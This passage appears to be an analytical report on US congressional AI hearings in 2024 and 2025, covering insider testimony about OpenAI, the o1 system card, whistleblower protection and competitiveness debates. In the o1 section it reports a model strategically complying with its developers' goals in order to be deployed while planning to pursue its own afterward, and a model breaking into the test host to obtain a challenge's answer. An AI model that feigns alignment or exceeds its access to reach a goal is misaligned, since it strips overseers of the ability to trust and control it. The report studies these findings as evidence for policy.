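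Mace also raised a practical problem with having companies report their test results. Hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before, and Mace asked whether the department could keep details of the most powerful AI systems from China. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, said it could but did not explain how, and Chilson said it could not.

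Mace also exaggerated a claim as she repeated it. In her opening statement she said that the order made companies hand over sensitive data "regularly". When she questioned the witnesses, she said "on a daily basis", and a few minutes later "on an ongoing basis". Nobody corrected her, but Chilson later told her that, when the order came out, people had understood that no existing model was large enough to trigger the reporting rules, though the rules also applied to companies planning a model that large.

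## September 2024: former employees as sources on what companies know

By September 2024, members of Congress had been repeating warnings from AI executives and professors for more than a year. Neither group could give a disinterested account of what happened inside the companies, because the executives had products to sell and the professors worked elsewhere. On 17 September, Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held its sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to a press release carried by PublicNow (2024). This time it invited people who had seen the companies from the inside.

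The four witnesses testified under oath. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, researching how people could understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell started an ethical AI team at Google and by then worked for Hugging Face. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, spoke mostly about elections and fake images, and opposed exempting open-weights models from AI laws.

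### Expectations, security and deadlines

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony*, focused on what people inside the companies expected. She wrote that outsiders often treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human, as science fiction or marketing, while the companies' scientists and engineers took it entirely seriously. Many of them thought they could achieve it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought they could do so within one to three.

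Many of the same people thought it could be extremely dangerous, and Toner quoted some of their public statements in a footnote. Dario Amodei had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. Altman had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", which was plainer than his answer to the subcommittee in May 2023.

None of this shows that AGI is near, because people who believe in AGI are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and the company raises money on the same belief. Toner gave no survey or count for "many", and she wrote that she did not know how long there was to prepare. But her main argument depended only on what staff believed. If a company's own staff think their product might cause a disaster, the company should be unusually careful. She wrote that some companies instead let launch dates determine how much safety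 work they did.

In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) wrote that for long periods while he was at OpenAI, security vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A senator could not have learned this from a published test. The claim is about theft by employees, so it is weaker evidence that foreign hackers could have broken in, although a foreign government could recruit an employee. Saunders did not say when these periods were or whether OpenAI had since fixed the problem.

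According to the transcript by Hendrix, he also said that OpenAI would start telling customers when a product would ship, and that the amount of safety work then depended on the time left and on office politics. The company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed its researchers down.

Two other witnesses had seen similar incentives elsewhere. Harris recalled someone at Facebook who avoided teams like Harris's because their members could never show their achievements. Mitchell said that nobody gets promoted for preventing bad headlines. Their accounts make it less likely that Saunders was just airing a grievance about one employer, but they do not confirm what he said about any particular OpenAI release.

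### What Toner could say about OpenAI's board

Toner wrote that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, and she gave two examples.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, had set up a joint deployment safety board to review uses of OpenAI's models. Toner said that in the board's early days, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Altman had told Senator John Kennedy in June 2023 that a safety board reviewed OpenAI's most novel models. He may have meant the same board, in which case Toner's testimony gave the subcommittee an example of a release that bypassed its review.

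Congress had probably already heard about this episode. *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (The Verge, 2024) describes an August letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the 2022 testing of an unreleased version of GPT-4. Toner's testimony added a sworn account from someone who had been on OpenAI's board that year.

Her other example was GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant that OpenAI launched the day before a competing Google event. She said people inside the company had raised concerns that OpenAI had not fully carried out its safety commitments. She was not a direct witness, because she had left the board about six months before the May 2024 launch. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reported that employees had also warned that OpenAI rushed through safety testing. In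 a statement reprinted by CapEdge, an OpenAI spokesperson had replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

The published results do not settle that dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the model as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk for cyberattacks, autonomy, and biological and other weapons. Those ratings are reassuring only if the tests were thorough, which the employees doubted.

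Josh Hawley then read out Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI tests every new system extensively, brings in outside experts and builds in robust safeguards. He asked Toner if it was accurate. She said it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that the real questions were how much was enough and who decided. A company could describe its testing as extensive whether it involved its safety team from the start or handed the team a finished product a couple of weeks before launch.

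When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, the witness said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat fewer if they were wrong. Hawley would probably have preferred a flat no, but her answer was more useful because it explained how Altman's statement could be true and still give the senators little information.

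### Why the accounts were hard to check

Toner told Hawley that she would elaborate as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". She had more access to OpenAI's leadership than anyone else on the panel, yet both of her examples were already public. The senators could not know whether she had left out worse incidents.

Former employees also saw only part of their company, and only until they left. Saunders's knowledge of OpenAI's security was at least seven months old. Current staff can miss things too. Harris told the hearing that Hugging Face still hosted versions of an image generator whose training data had included images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied that she had not known this.

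Neither Toner nor Saunders supplied internal documents. The only appendix to Saunders's statement was a public letter that he and other AI company employees had signed. A dated record of one vulnerability would have let the subcommittee ask OpenAI a precise question, though Saunders might have broken an agreement by handing it over. The senators could have requested such records directly from OpenAI.

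Hawley said the witnesses lacked the executives' vested interest in "painting that rosy picture". That was fair, but people who resign in protest are not typical of a company's staff. Colleagues who thought the precautions were adequate mostly stayed, and none of them testified.

### Saunders and the o1 system card

Saunders's main evidence about biological weapons concerned models that OpenAI released seven months after he resigned, so it did not come from inside the company. The models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were trained to reason at length before answering and came out on 12 September, five days before the hearing. Saunders told the senators that the new system was the "first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

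He closely followed the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, in which OpenAI (2024) reported that the models could help experts with "operational planning" of this kind. He kept the important limits that the help was for experts, with planning, and with an existing threat. But he left out OpenAI's rating of medium on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, its judgment that "this risk is limited" because such experts already know a lot, and its statement that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

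Calling o1 the "first system" was too broad. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low in this category, so o1 was a step up on the company's own scale, but the system card does not rule out that another company's model had reached a similar level earlier. Amodei had reported early signs of such a risk to the same subcommittee in July 2023.

The evidence behind the medium rating was mixed. OpenAI had 44 biology experts compare models' answers with answers written by human experts. They judged o1-preview's answer more accurate than the human one 72% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o, and easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. The comparison was demanding because the human answers were among the best from an earlier test in which experts had used the internet. But the experts judging the answers did not try them out, so the test measured only how good the answers looked to them.

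OpenAI also gave six biologists a week with o1-preview. All six said it helped significantly beyond what the internet offers, and two said it supplied information they would not have found online. They also found it invented citations and struggled with very long laboratory procedures. Unlike OpenAI's January 2024 trial of GPT-4, this exercise had no control group. Both exercises used versions without the final safety training, and OpenAI reported that versions with that training consistently refused at some stages of the process.

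OpenAI's statement about non-experts had the weakest support. It said that creating a threat required hands-on skills "that the models cannot replace", but it was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the meantime it relied on written questions. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post by an Open Philanthropy employee writing in a personal capacity, examined three sets of multiple-choice questions:

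| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 57% | 81% (final version) | About 79%, with Google |
| Unwritten knowledge about biological threats | 67% | 69% (near-final version, before safety training) | Not reported |
| Planning how to copy and combine DNA | 39% | 39% (near-final version, before safety training) | About 60%, with specialized software |

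Only the DNA test showed a clear gap between the model and experts, and its designers had not meant it to measure terrorism risk. The post's author concluded that nobody could tell from these results whether o1-preview was below the threshold for high risk. That mattered because OpenAI's own rules barred it from releasing a high-risk model without extra safeguards. The sentence Saunders left out was the most reassuring one in OpenAI's summary, but it also had the least evidence behind it.

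The laboratory trial of summer 2025, which tested newer and more capable models, suggests that OpenAI was probably right about beginners anyway.

OpenAI had also called the ability to help experts a possible "leading indicator of future developments", which supports Saunders's phrase "steps towards". The rating stayed at medium when OpenAI released the full o1 model in December 2024, and it was still medium in the *o3-mini System Card*. OpenAI applied precautionary safeguards to ChatGPT agent ten months after Saunders testified.

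Saunders missed better support in the same document for two of his other warnings. He said that OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigor. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, received o1-preview on 3 September and had to finish by 9 September. It reported that in that time it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities. OpenAI also ran many of its tests on a near-final version, and the final version did noticeably better on some of them. The final version solved 43% of high-school hacking challenges, compared with about 27% for the near-final one.

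He also warned about systems that might hide misbehavior until companies deployed them. Apollo Research had placed o1-preview in artificial scenarios where its goal conflicted with its developers' goals. The model sometimes chose the option the developers wanted so that they would deploy it, and wrote that it could pursue its own goal afterwards. Apollo did not think the model could cause a catastrophe this way, but its tests could not rule that out.

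In a separate hacking exercise, the target computer failed to start because of a bug. The model found a way into the system running the test, launched a modified copy of the target and read the answer from it. OpenAI called this benign but wrote that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Stuart Russell had warned the subcommittee about the same tendency in July 2023. Nobody at the 2024 hearing mentioned either result.

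Saunders used a different o1 result to argue that AGI might be only three years away. He said the system had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, and had done better than he had as a student. But competition problems are short and well defined, and by AGI he meant systems that could work independently for long periods. OpenAI rated o1 low for autonomy and warned that success on hour-long tasks did not necessarily carry over to research lasting months.

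### Mitchell's case about research practice

Mitchell was worried about how little developers knew about their models' training data. In the introduction to her *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) described showing photographs of a huge explosion to an AI system she had built. The explosion had wounded dozens of people, but the system commented on how great it was, because its training data was mostly cheerful captions.

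She listed four gaps in the industry's work. Researchers had no mature science of how training data affects a model's output, and they seldom measured data and models rigorously. Developers did little to foresee harm before they built a system, and they disclosed too little about how they had built it. She asked for research grants and mandatory documentation, some of which companies could show only to approved auditors. She mainly discussed present harms, including discrimination, loss of privacy and sexual images made without consent.

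Mitchell had helped invent the model card, the kind of document from which Saunders took his evidence. By her standards, the o1 card lacked detail on the most important subject, the training data. OpenAI described it only as public data, licensed data and data it had made itself, so a reader could not tell which sources the models had learned biology from.

She argued that studying data better would also help with catastrophic risks, because a model is most likely to do something dangerous if its training data contains something similar. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments of 2025, which removed text about dangerous biology before training, gave her argument some support. It is weaker for a model like o1, which also learns by trial and error which strategies succeed, so inspecting the data might not have predicted what o1 did in the hacking exercise.

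Her appendix corrected common misunderstandings, including some that matter for drafting laws. She asked Congress not to make "accuracy" the required measure in legislation, since the priority for a cancer test, for example, may be to avoid missing cases. She warned that a company claiming to be open about its "training data" might mean only the small set used for final adjustments. She called "general purpose" a myth, because a system can do only the tasks represented in its data. She also wrote that machines do not learn as people do, and compared training a model to pressing dough into a mold.

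Her correction about language went further than her evidence. The appendix states that a model cannot translate Bengali without having been trained on any. But she was disputing Google's narrower claim that its model had not been trained on matching Bengali and English sentences, and in a footnote she wrote only that she was "skeptical" of it.

The appendix also conflicted with Toner's testimony. Toner had quoted a paper saying that many important behaviors "emerge unpredictably" as companies spend more on models. Mitchell wrote that researchers did not agree that any behaviors were emergent. They may have meant different things, since Toner's source was about whether new abilities were predictable, and Mitchell was partly concerned with whether they came from the data. A senator could have asked them to clarify, and their answers would have been relevant to whether testing today's models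 helps predict what later ones will do.

### What the senators tested and what they accepted

Seven senators asked questions. Kennedy asked about labels and licenses, Amy Klobuchar about journalism and election fakes, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and AI agents.

| Claim | The witness's basis | What senators did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders's own experience | Did not ask about it |
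| o1 can help experts plan to reproduce a biological threat | OpenAI's system card | Did not ask about it |
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without approval | Press reports, and Toner's time on the board | Asked for the example, but not what OpenAI's board did next |
| Some insiders expect AGI in one to three years | Toner's contacts in the industry | Blumenthal repeated it without "some" |
| Companies have cut their safety teams | Harris's experience and a report he attached | Blumenthal asked whether all of them had |
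| OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticize it | Saunders's own departure | Accepted it without asking for the agreement |

In reply to a question from Blumenthal, Harris gave an exception, saying that TikTok had been hiring safety staff while its competitors dismissed theirs. Blumenthal had read Toner's forecast in advance, but in his opening statement he called one to three years "the latest prediction" before the committee. Toner had given that as the shortest estimate and 10 or 20 years as a common one. Blumenthal had similarly shortened the witnesses' timelines in July 2023.

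He did ask for predictions at the end. Saunders said he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, though it would probably take longer. His written statement had called AGI in three years "plausible" without giving a probability. Three years from the hearing is September 2027. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence meant for an AI system, and would rather see companies build models for specific tasks.

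The senators also missed a chance to compare Saunders's testimony with what OpenAI had told Congress. Five senators had asked the company about its safety and employment practices in a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety. Saunders testified that the leaders of the team responsible for controlling future AI systems had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Both statements could be true, depending on how OpenAI counted the computing resources it devoted to safety. A senator could have asked Saunders how much computing power his team had received.

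The hearing's web page, *Oversight of AI* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists the four written statements but no answers to written questions. The competing accounts of OpenAI's past security and the adequacy of its GPT-4o testing therefore still rest only on each side's own claims.

### Whistleblower protection

Blumenthal asked all the witnesses about protecting whistleblowers. Saunders said OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. The agreement also barred those who signed from telling anyone they had done so. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had already written to Altman on 1 August that he feared such agreements were "stifling your employees", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Employee Nondisclosure Agreements Questioned by Grassley* (2024).

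Toner said banning those agreements would not be enough, because whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a model after hurried testing was usually legal. An employee would have to guess whether an existing law applied, perhaps one about misleading investors. Saunders wanted protection for people who report serious risks to society even if no one has broken a law. He also wanted a named government contact who would understand the problem and could act on it.

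*Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) recounts that Mitchell suggested an agency workers could call with a hypothetical question before deciding what to do. She doubted that legal protection would be enough on its own. In her written testimony, she noted that companies can usually dismiss American workers without giving a reason, which makes retaliation easy to disguise.

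Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025. It lists five cosponsors, including Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned the witnesses in September. The hearing may have helped win their support, but Grassley had been pursuing the issue before then. His office's reasons for the bill, given in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, centered on companies' "alleged use" of restrictive agreements, one of which Saunders had already described under oath.

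The bill would let workers report a security hole or a safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to the summary in Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. The bill would cover the kind of vulnerability Saunders described, which may not have broken any law. The summary does not mention the specialist contact he asked for.

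The bill was still in committee in June 2026. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

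## 2025: evidence about China, chips and the cost of regulation

In January 2025, Republicans, who already controlled the House, took control of the Senate, and Donald Trump returned to the White House. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that competed well with the leading American ones. Over the following months, committees mostly heard evidence about American competitiveness, which covered investment, chips, energy, the cost of regulation and the country's position relative to China.

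Most witnesses used this evidence to argue that the United States should build faster and regulate less. Their claims need the same checks as the earlier claims about biological weapons: where each number came from, how it was measured, and whether it supports the policy they wanted.

### Electricity and DeepSeek in April

The House held at least four AI hearings between 1 and 9 April. The first, before an Oversight subcommittee, was about data centers and power. The newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025) lists four witnesses: two policy analysts, the head of a data center trade group and a Democratic witness from the consumer group Public Citizen. Members submitted an article on Google's water use and a think tank's report on AI's energy needs, according to the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025).

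A Judiciary subcommittee on regulation and antitrust met the next day. POPVOX's website, which compiles congressional documents, lists 24 articles, letters and statements that members submitted for the hearing, not counting written questions and answers. Only one, a 2023 news story on a warning from Elon Musk, was about AI as a threat to civilization. Lou Correa, a Democrat, submitted 13 of the 24, mostly on immigrant founders, Chinese universities and the Trump administration's tariffs and research cuts. Democrats were also using evidence about competitiveness, but to argue against the president's policies.

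On 8 April a House Science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, testified. His summary, which the institute later published, describes DeepSeek's R1 as a match for leading American models at a lower cost but gives no figure. The word "cost" could mean the cost of the final training run, the cost of the whole research program including chips and salaries, or the price customers pay, which a company can lower without finding a cheaper way to train a model.

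The full House Energy and Commerce Committee met on 9 April. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, said he got the idea for the hearing from a talk by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and summed up the subject as "the U.S. versus China" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). Schmidt cited DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, as a sign that China was moving from imitation to real innovation (*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, 2025). He may have been right, but his eight-page testimony contains no test results or references.

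David Turk, deputy energy secretary under President Biden, made a better-sourced claim that data centers could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, compared with 4.4% in 2023. Both figures came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as R&D World reported. They cover all data centers, including those that run email and video, and 12% is the high end of the projection. Senator Maria Cantwell repeated the 12% figure in May without giving the year or the source.

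Schmidt wrote that the future of computing might require "100x more energy", but gave no starting point or date. He may have meant single sites, since he described planned data centers of up to 10 gigawatts, a hundred times the size of a 100-megawatt one. He almost certainly didn't mean all American data centers within a few years, because a hundred times their 4.4% share of US electricity use would be more than four times the country's total.

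Two senators also drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same number, and neither named a source. In May the Republican Bernie Moreno complained that wind and solar had made up 90% of new power generation the year before. The Democrat Ed Markey welcomed the fact that wind, solar and batteries had made up 94% of new capacity.

### How far ahead the United States was

The Senate Commerce Committee held the largest hearing of the spring on 8 May. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, had said in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the hearing would help find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. All four companies stood to gain from faster construction and lighter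 rules. POPVOX's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) identifies the official record, and Hendrix's site, Tech Policy Press, published a transcript the next day.

Cruz asked each witness how close China was. Altman, who was probably in the best position to know, said it was very hard to say, but that the gap was "not a huge amount of time". Smith called it a close race. Two Republican senators, Eric Schmitt and Cynthia Lummis, gave more precise estimates. Schmitt supposed that China was two to six months behind on language models and perhaps a couple of years behind on chips. Lummis said the lead was "shrinking to about only six months". Neither gave a source, and Lummis did not say what the lead had been.

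One way to measure a lead in months is to count the time between an American model first reaching some score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. The result depends on which test you choose and whether you include unreleased models. Nobody at the hearing explained which method, if any, was used to produce the numbers.

If the lead is six months, a six-month delay would be serious, but even a reliable estimate of the lead would not have shown senators whether a particular law would cause that delay. Altman said OpenAI's new products often reached Europe "some number of months" late because of a long process before release, but he named no product and gave no dates.

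Smith gave firmer evidence of delay, saying that Microsoft usually got local and state permits for its data centers in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. That is a good argument for speeding up wetlands permits, but it is not evidence about whether developers should have to test AI models.

Cruz also asked how big a deal DeepSeek had been. Altman, whose company competes with DeepSeek, said it was "not a huge deal", though he credited it with a good open model and an app that had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads. Su and Smith considered it moderately important, and Intrator thought it had mainly made the public aware of Chinese competition. None of the four gave a training cost or a test score. Smith gave the most useful answer when Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, asked about security. He said Microsoft barred its employees from using the DeepSeek app,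 which could send data to China, but had been able to inspect and modify the downloadable model.

All four executives welcomed the end of a Biden administration rule that limited chip sales to many countries. Smith argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win, and that Huawei's success in mobile networks had shown how hard it is to displace an early supplier. His argument is reasonable but rests on one case. When Altman made a similar point about products, he admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit".

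Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, used the Chinese threat to argue for tighter export controls. On 17 September he told a House subcommittee that selling China all the Nvidia H20 chips then under consideration would roughly double its capacity for running advanced models. The executives had mostly been discussing sales to third countries, so their position was partly compatible with his. But agreeing that America had to beat China did not settle which chips companies should be allowed to sell.

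### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified to the Senate in both 2023 and 2025, so his statements offer the clearest comparison between the two years. His written testimony of May 2023, for the Senate Judiciary Committee, has more than 40 footnotes and a long section on safety. He described outside experts testing whether GPT-4 would help with conventional and unconventional weapons, and wrote that the model refused more than 99% of requests for prohibited content.

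Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, used no footnotes and covered the dangers in one paragraph of three sentences. In the last sentence he said, without giving evidence, that OpenAI tests its models "relentlessly" and leads the industry in transparency. He was now confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, but he said less than before about what could go wrong. He spent much of his spoken opening on a story about his childhood computer and did not mention any danger.

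Altman's position on licensing changed just as much. In 2023 he proposed an agency that would license powerful models and require them to pass tests before release. Two years later Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous."

Cruz's wording made that answer easier to give. Altman didn't say that he still favored licenses for the few most dangerous models and objected only to a broader system, and no senator asked him what had become of his proposal. When Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

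Altman still said self-regulation was not enough when Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked him about it. But he added that "as I've learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He also told John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, and Axios (2025) described a dramatic shift at the Capitol toward little or no regulation.

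New evidence that AI was safer does not seem to explain Altman's change of position. He cited none, apart from saying he was proud of OpenAI's safety record, and a month later OpenAI executives said they expected coming models to reach the company's "high" level of biological risk. But his circumstances had changed. OpenAI now had 500 million weekly users and was a partner in Stargate, a planned $500 billion investment in data centers, and he was speaking to a committee whose chairman disliked regulation. He may also have sincerely changed his mind after two years of releasing models without a catastrophe.

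### Thierer's case against state laws

On 21 May, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI laws in Europe and US states. About a week earlier, the full committee had already approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill.

Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, supported the moratorium by arguing that light regulation in the 1990s had made American technology companies dominant, while heavy regulation had ruined Europe's. He said states were now copying Europe, which would hurt small companies and help China. He also argued that existing laws already covered the harms AI might cause, so Congress should stop states from adding more.

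He supplied 33 endnotes, far more than most witnesses in these hearings. Ten cite his own work, and none cites a peer-reviewed study. In 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee complained that AI safety researchers relied too much on one another's findings, and that objection applies at least as well to his testimony.

His best numbers came from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which valued the digital economy's output at more than $4 trillion in 2022 and counted 8.9 million jobs in it. These official statistics measure the industry's size, but for the claim that light regulation had caused its growth, he cited his own commentary.

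The evidence about Europe was also weak. Thierer wrote that Europe had "decimated" its digital sector and cited his own newspaper article and a magazine. The two chairmen who had compared the American and European economies that spring gave different figures. Guthrie had read that the two were similar in size in 2008 and that America's was now about 80% larger. Cruz said they had been nearly identical in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50% larger. He attributed almost all of the gap to technology and to shale gas and oil, but shale drilling has little to do with software regulation. The EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024, too late to explain the gap.

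Thierer's most repeated figure was the more than 1,000 AI bills that states had introduced in less than five months. His source was a newsletter from 13 February, which could not have counted bills through May. The total was probably about right, since he attributes a similar count to the subcommittee's hearing memo in his summary, but it covers only proposals. Turner Lee (2025), in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, cited the National Conference of State Legislatures as reporting that just over 100 measures in 38 states had become law by July.

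In September, Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, blurred the difference between bills and laws. She said in her opening statement that legislators had introduced more than a thousand bills. When Nancy Mace questioned her, Fabrizio called them "a thousand different potential laws" that small companies had to comply with, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Companies have to comply only with bills that pass. The better question was how many of the 100 or so new laws affected a typical AI company and what compliance would cost it.

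Thierer did not answer that question. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of requirements, and cited a blog post whose title is a question about how much AI legislation might cost, but did not quote an estimate from it. As evidence of the burden on small companies, he cited a startup advocacy group and an article from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

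He also wrote that state rules would mean less economic growth. He cited two sources on whether advanced AI could cause explosive growth, a 2021 report from Open Philanthropy and a 2023 preprint. Neither title mentions state regulation. Critics had accused Open Philanthropy of buying alarming conclusions about AI and biology, but here an opponent of regulation cited its research as evidence of AI's benefits.

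Thierer's evidence on politics was stronger. He quoted three Democratic governors who had worried about a patchwork of state laws or about overreach in their own states. Jared Polis of Colorado had signed a major AI law and then endorsed the federal moratorium, although governors rarely ask Congress to limit their own states' powers. Thierer also correctly reported that Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on the most powerful models. Cruz had told the Senate hearing that the bill was "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed it before Newsom vetoed it.

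Thierer also had good support for writing that existing laws apply to AI, since four federal agencies and the Massachusetts attorney general had officially said so. However, most of the laws he listed, such as those on product defects and deceptive practices, work mainly by punishing or compensating for harm after it happens. That may be adequate when a program wrongly denies someone a loan, but it would be little use after an engineered pandemic. He does not discuss catastrophic risk in his statement, although the moratorium could have stopped states from addressing it.

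He testified to the House again on 5 June, at an Oversight Committee hearing about how federal agencies could use AI. He says he argued for modernizing government computer systems and for lighter regulation generally. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill.

### The witnesses who still talked about risk

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution was the Democrats' witness on 17 September, as she had been at Mace's hearing in 2024. She warned that concentrating on China would let consumer protection "fall to the wayside". Her written testimony has 50 footnotes and describes actual cases, including software that screened reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania and flagged Black families disproportionately. Social workers disagreed with its risk scores about a third of the time. The disagreement is worth investigating, but it does not by itself show that the social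 workers were right.

She made a slip similar to those of other witnesses. In her oral testimony, she said that first-generation immigrants had founded or cofounded 77% of the top AI companies, but her written statement reads "first or second-generation".

Turner Lee still raised the harms of AI, but she told the subcommittee that she was "far more skeptical" of human-level AI and of existential threats in the foreseeable future. She cited a survey in which over three-quarters of respondents from a professional association of AI researchers doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI. The survey is decent evidence of expert opinion in early 2025. But researchers might expect human-level AI from some newer method, and a model does not have to match people at everything to help someone attack a computer network.

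Hammond, whom Democrats had not invited, talked more than any other witness about losing control of AI. He cited a finding by METR, the nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, that the length of tasks AI agents could perform was doubling every four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle software tasks that took human engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes. He said that after two more doublings, in 8 to 14 months, agents would be able to handle tasks that take a person a full working day.

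This was some of the best evidence at any of the 2025 hearings, because METR publishes its method and the forecast had a date. Hammond didn't mention an important qualification, that METR's number refers to tasks a model completes about half the time. He was still roughly right, because by late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

He was less careful about energy. He said China had added over 400 gigawatts to its grid in a year and the United States "approximately zero", because new renewables had only replaced retired coal plants. He gave no source aloud and did not say whether he had also subtracted retired plants from China's figure. Capacity figures also exaggerate the contribution of solar panels, which produce far less than their maximum most of the time.

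Mace asked Hammond what worried the witnesses most about AI that could build its own successors. He said it was losing control, either of the systems or of how widely they spread. She had also mentioned Elon Musk's forecast that AI might reach this point, often called the singularity, in 2026. Hammond called that date "pretty aggressive" and said he expected it within the decade. A few minutes later John McGuire, another Republican, told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026", and nobody corrected the mistake.

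McGuire then told the subcommittee that powering American AI by 2030 would require 500,000 acres of solar panels, a figure he had gotten from an AI chatbot the day before.

### Did competitiveness evidence displace safety evidence?

Competitiveness evidence displaced safety evidence only if committees gave it time, witnesses or questions that would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk. Hearing titles, witness lists and the content of questions can help test whether they did.

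| Hearing in 2025 | Title | Where catastrophic risk came up |
|---|---|---|
| House Judiciary, 2 April | Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition | One submitted article, from 2023 |
| House Science, 8 April | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | Not in Thierer's summary |
| House Energy and Commerce, 9 April | Converting Energy into Intelligence | Schmidt's written testimony |
| Senate Commerce, 8 May | Winning the AI Race | One senator's question and a remark by Smith |
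| House Energy and Commerce, 21 May | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership | Not in Thierer's testimony |
| House Oversight, 5 June | The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence | Not in Thierer's summary |
| House Oversight, 17 September | Shaping Tomorrow | Hammond's testimony and questions from three Republicans |

None of these titles includes the word "risk", "safety" or "oversight", while Blumenthal's subcommittee had used "Oversight of AI" for its hearings in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses changed as well. The fifteen people who testified at the hearings of 1 April, 9 April, 8 May and 17 September were mostly executives, trade group leaders and policy analysts, and none was a biosecurity specialist or an academic who studies AI safety.

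The senators' questions changed less. Twenty-two senators questioned the witnesses on 8 May, and none asked about biological weapons or loss of control. John Fetterman, a Democrat, came closest by asking Altman about the singularity, and Altman recommended "humility and some caution". The only mention of biological weapons came from Smith, who said that export rules should forbid using American models to make them. Senators had asked very little about catastrophe in May 2023 either, and nobody asked Amodei about biology in the first round of questions in July 2023.

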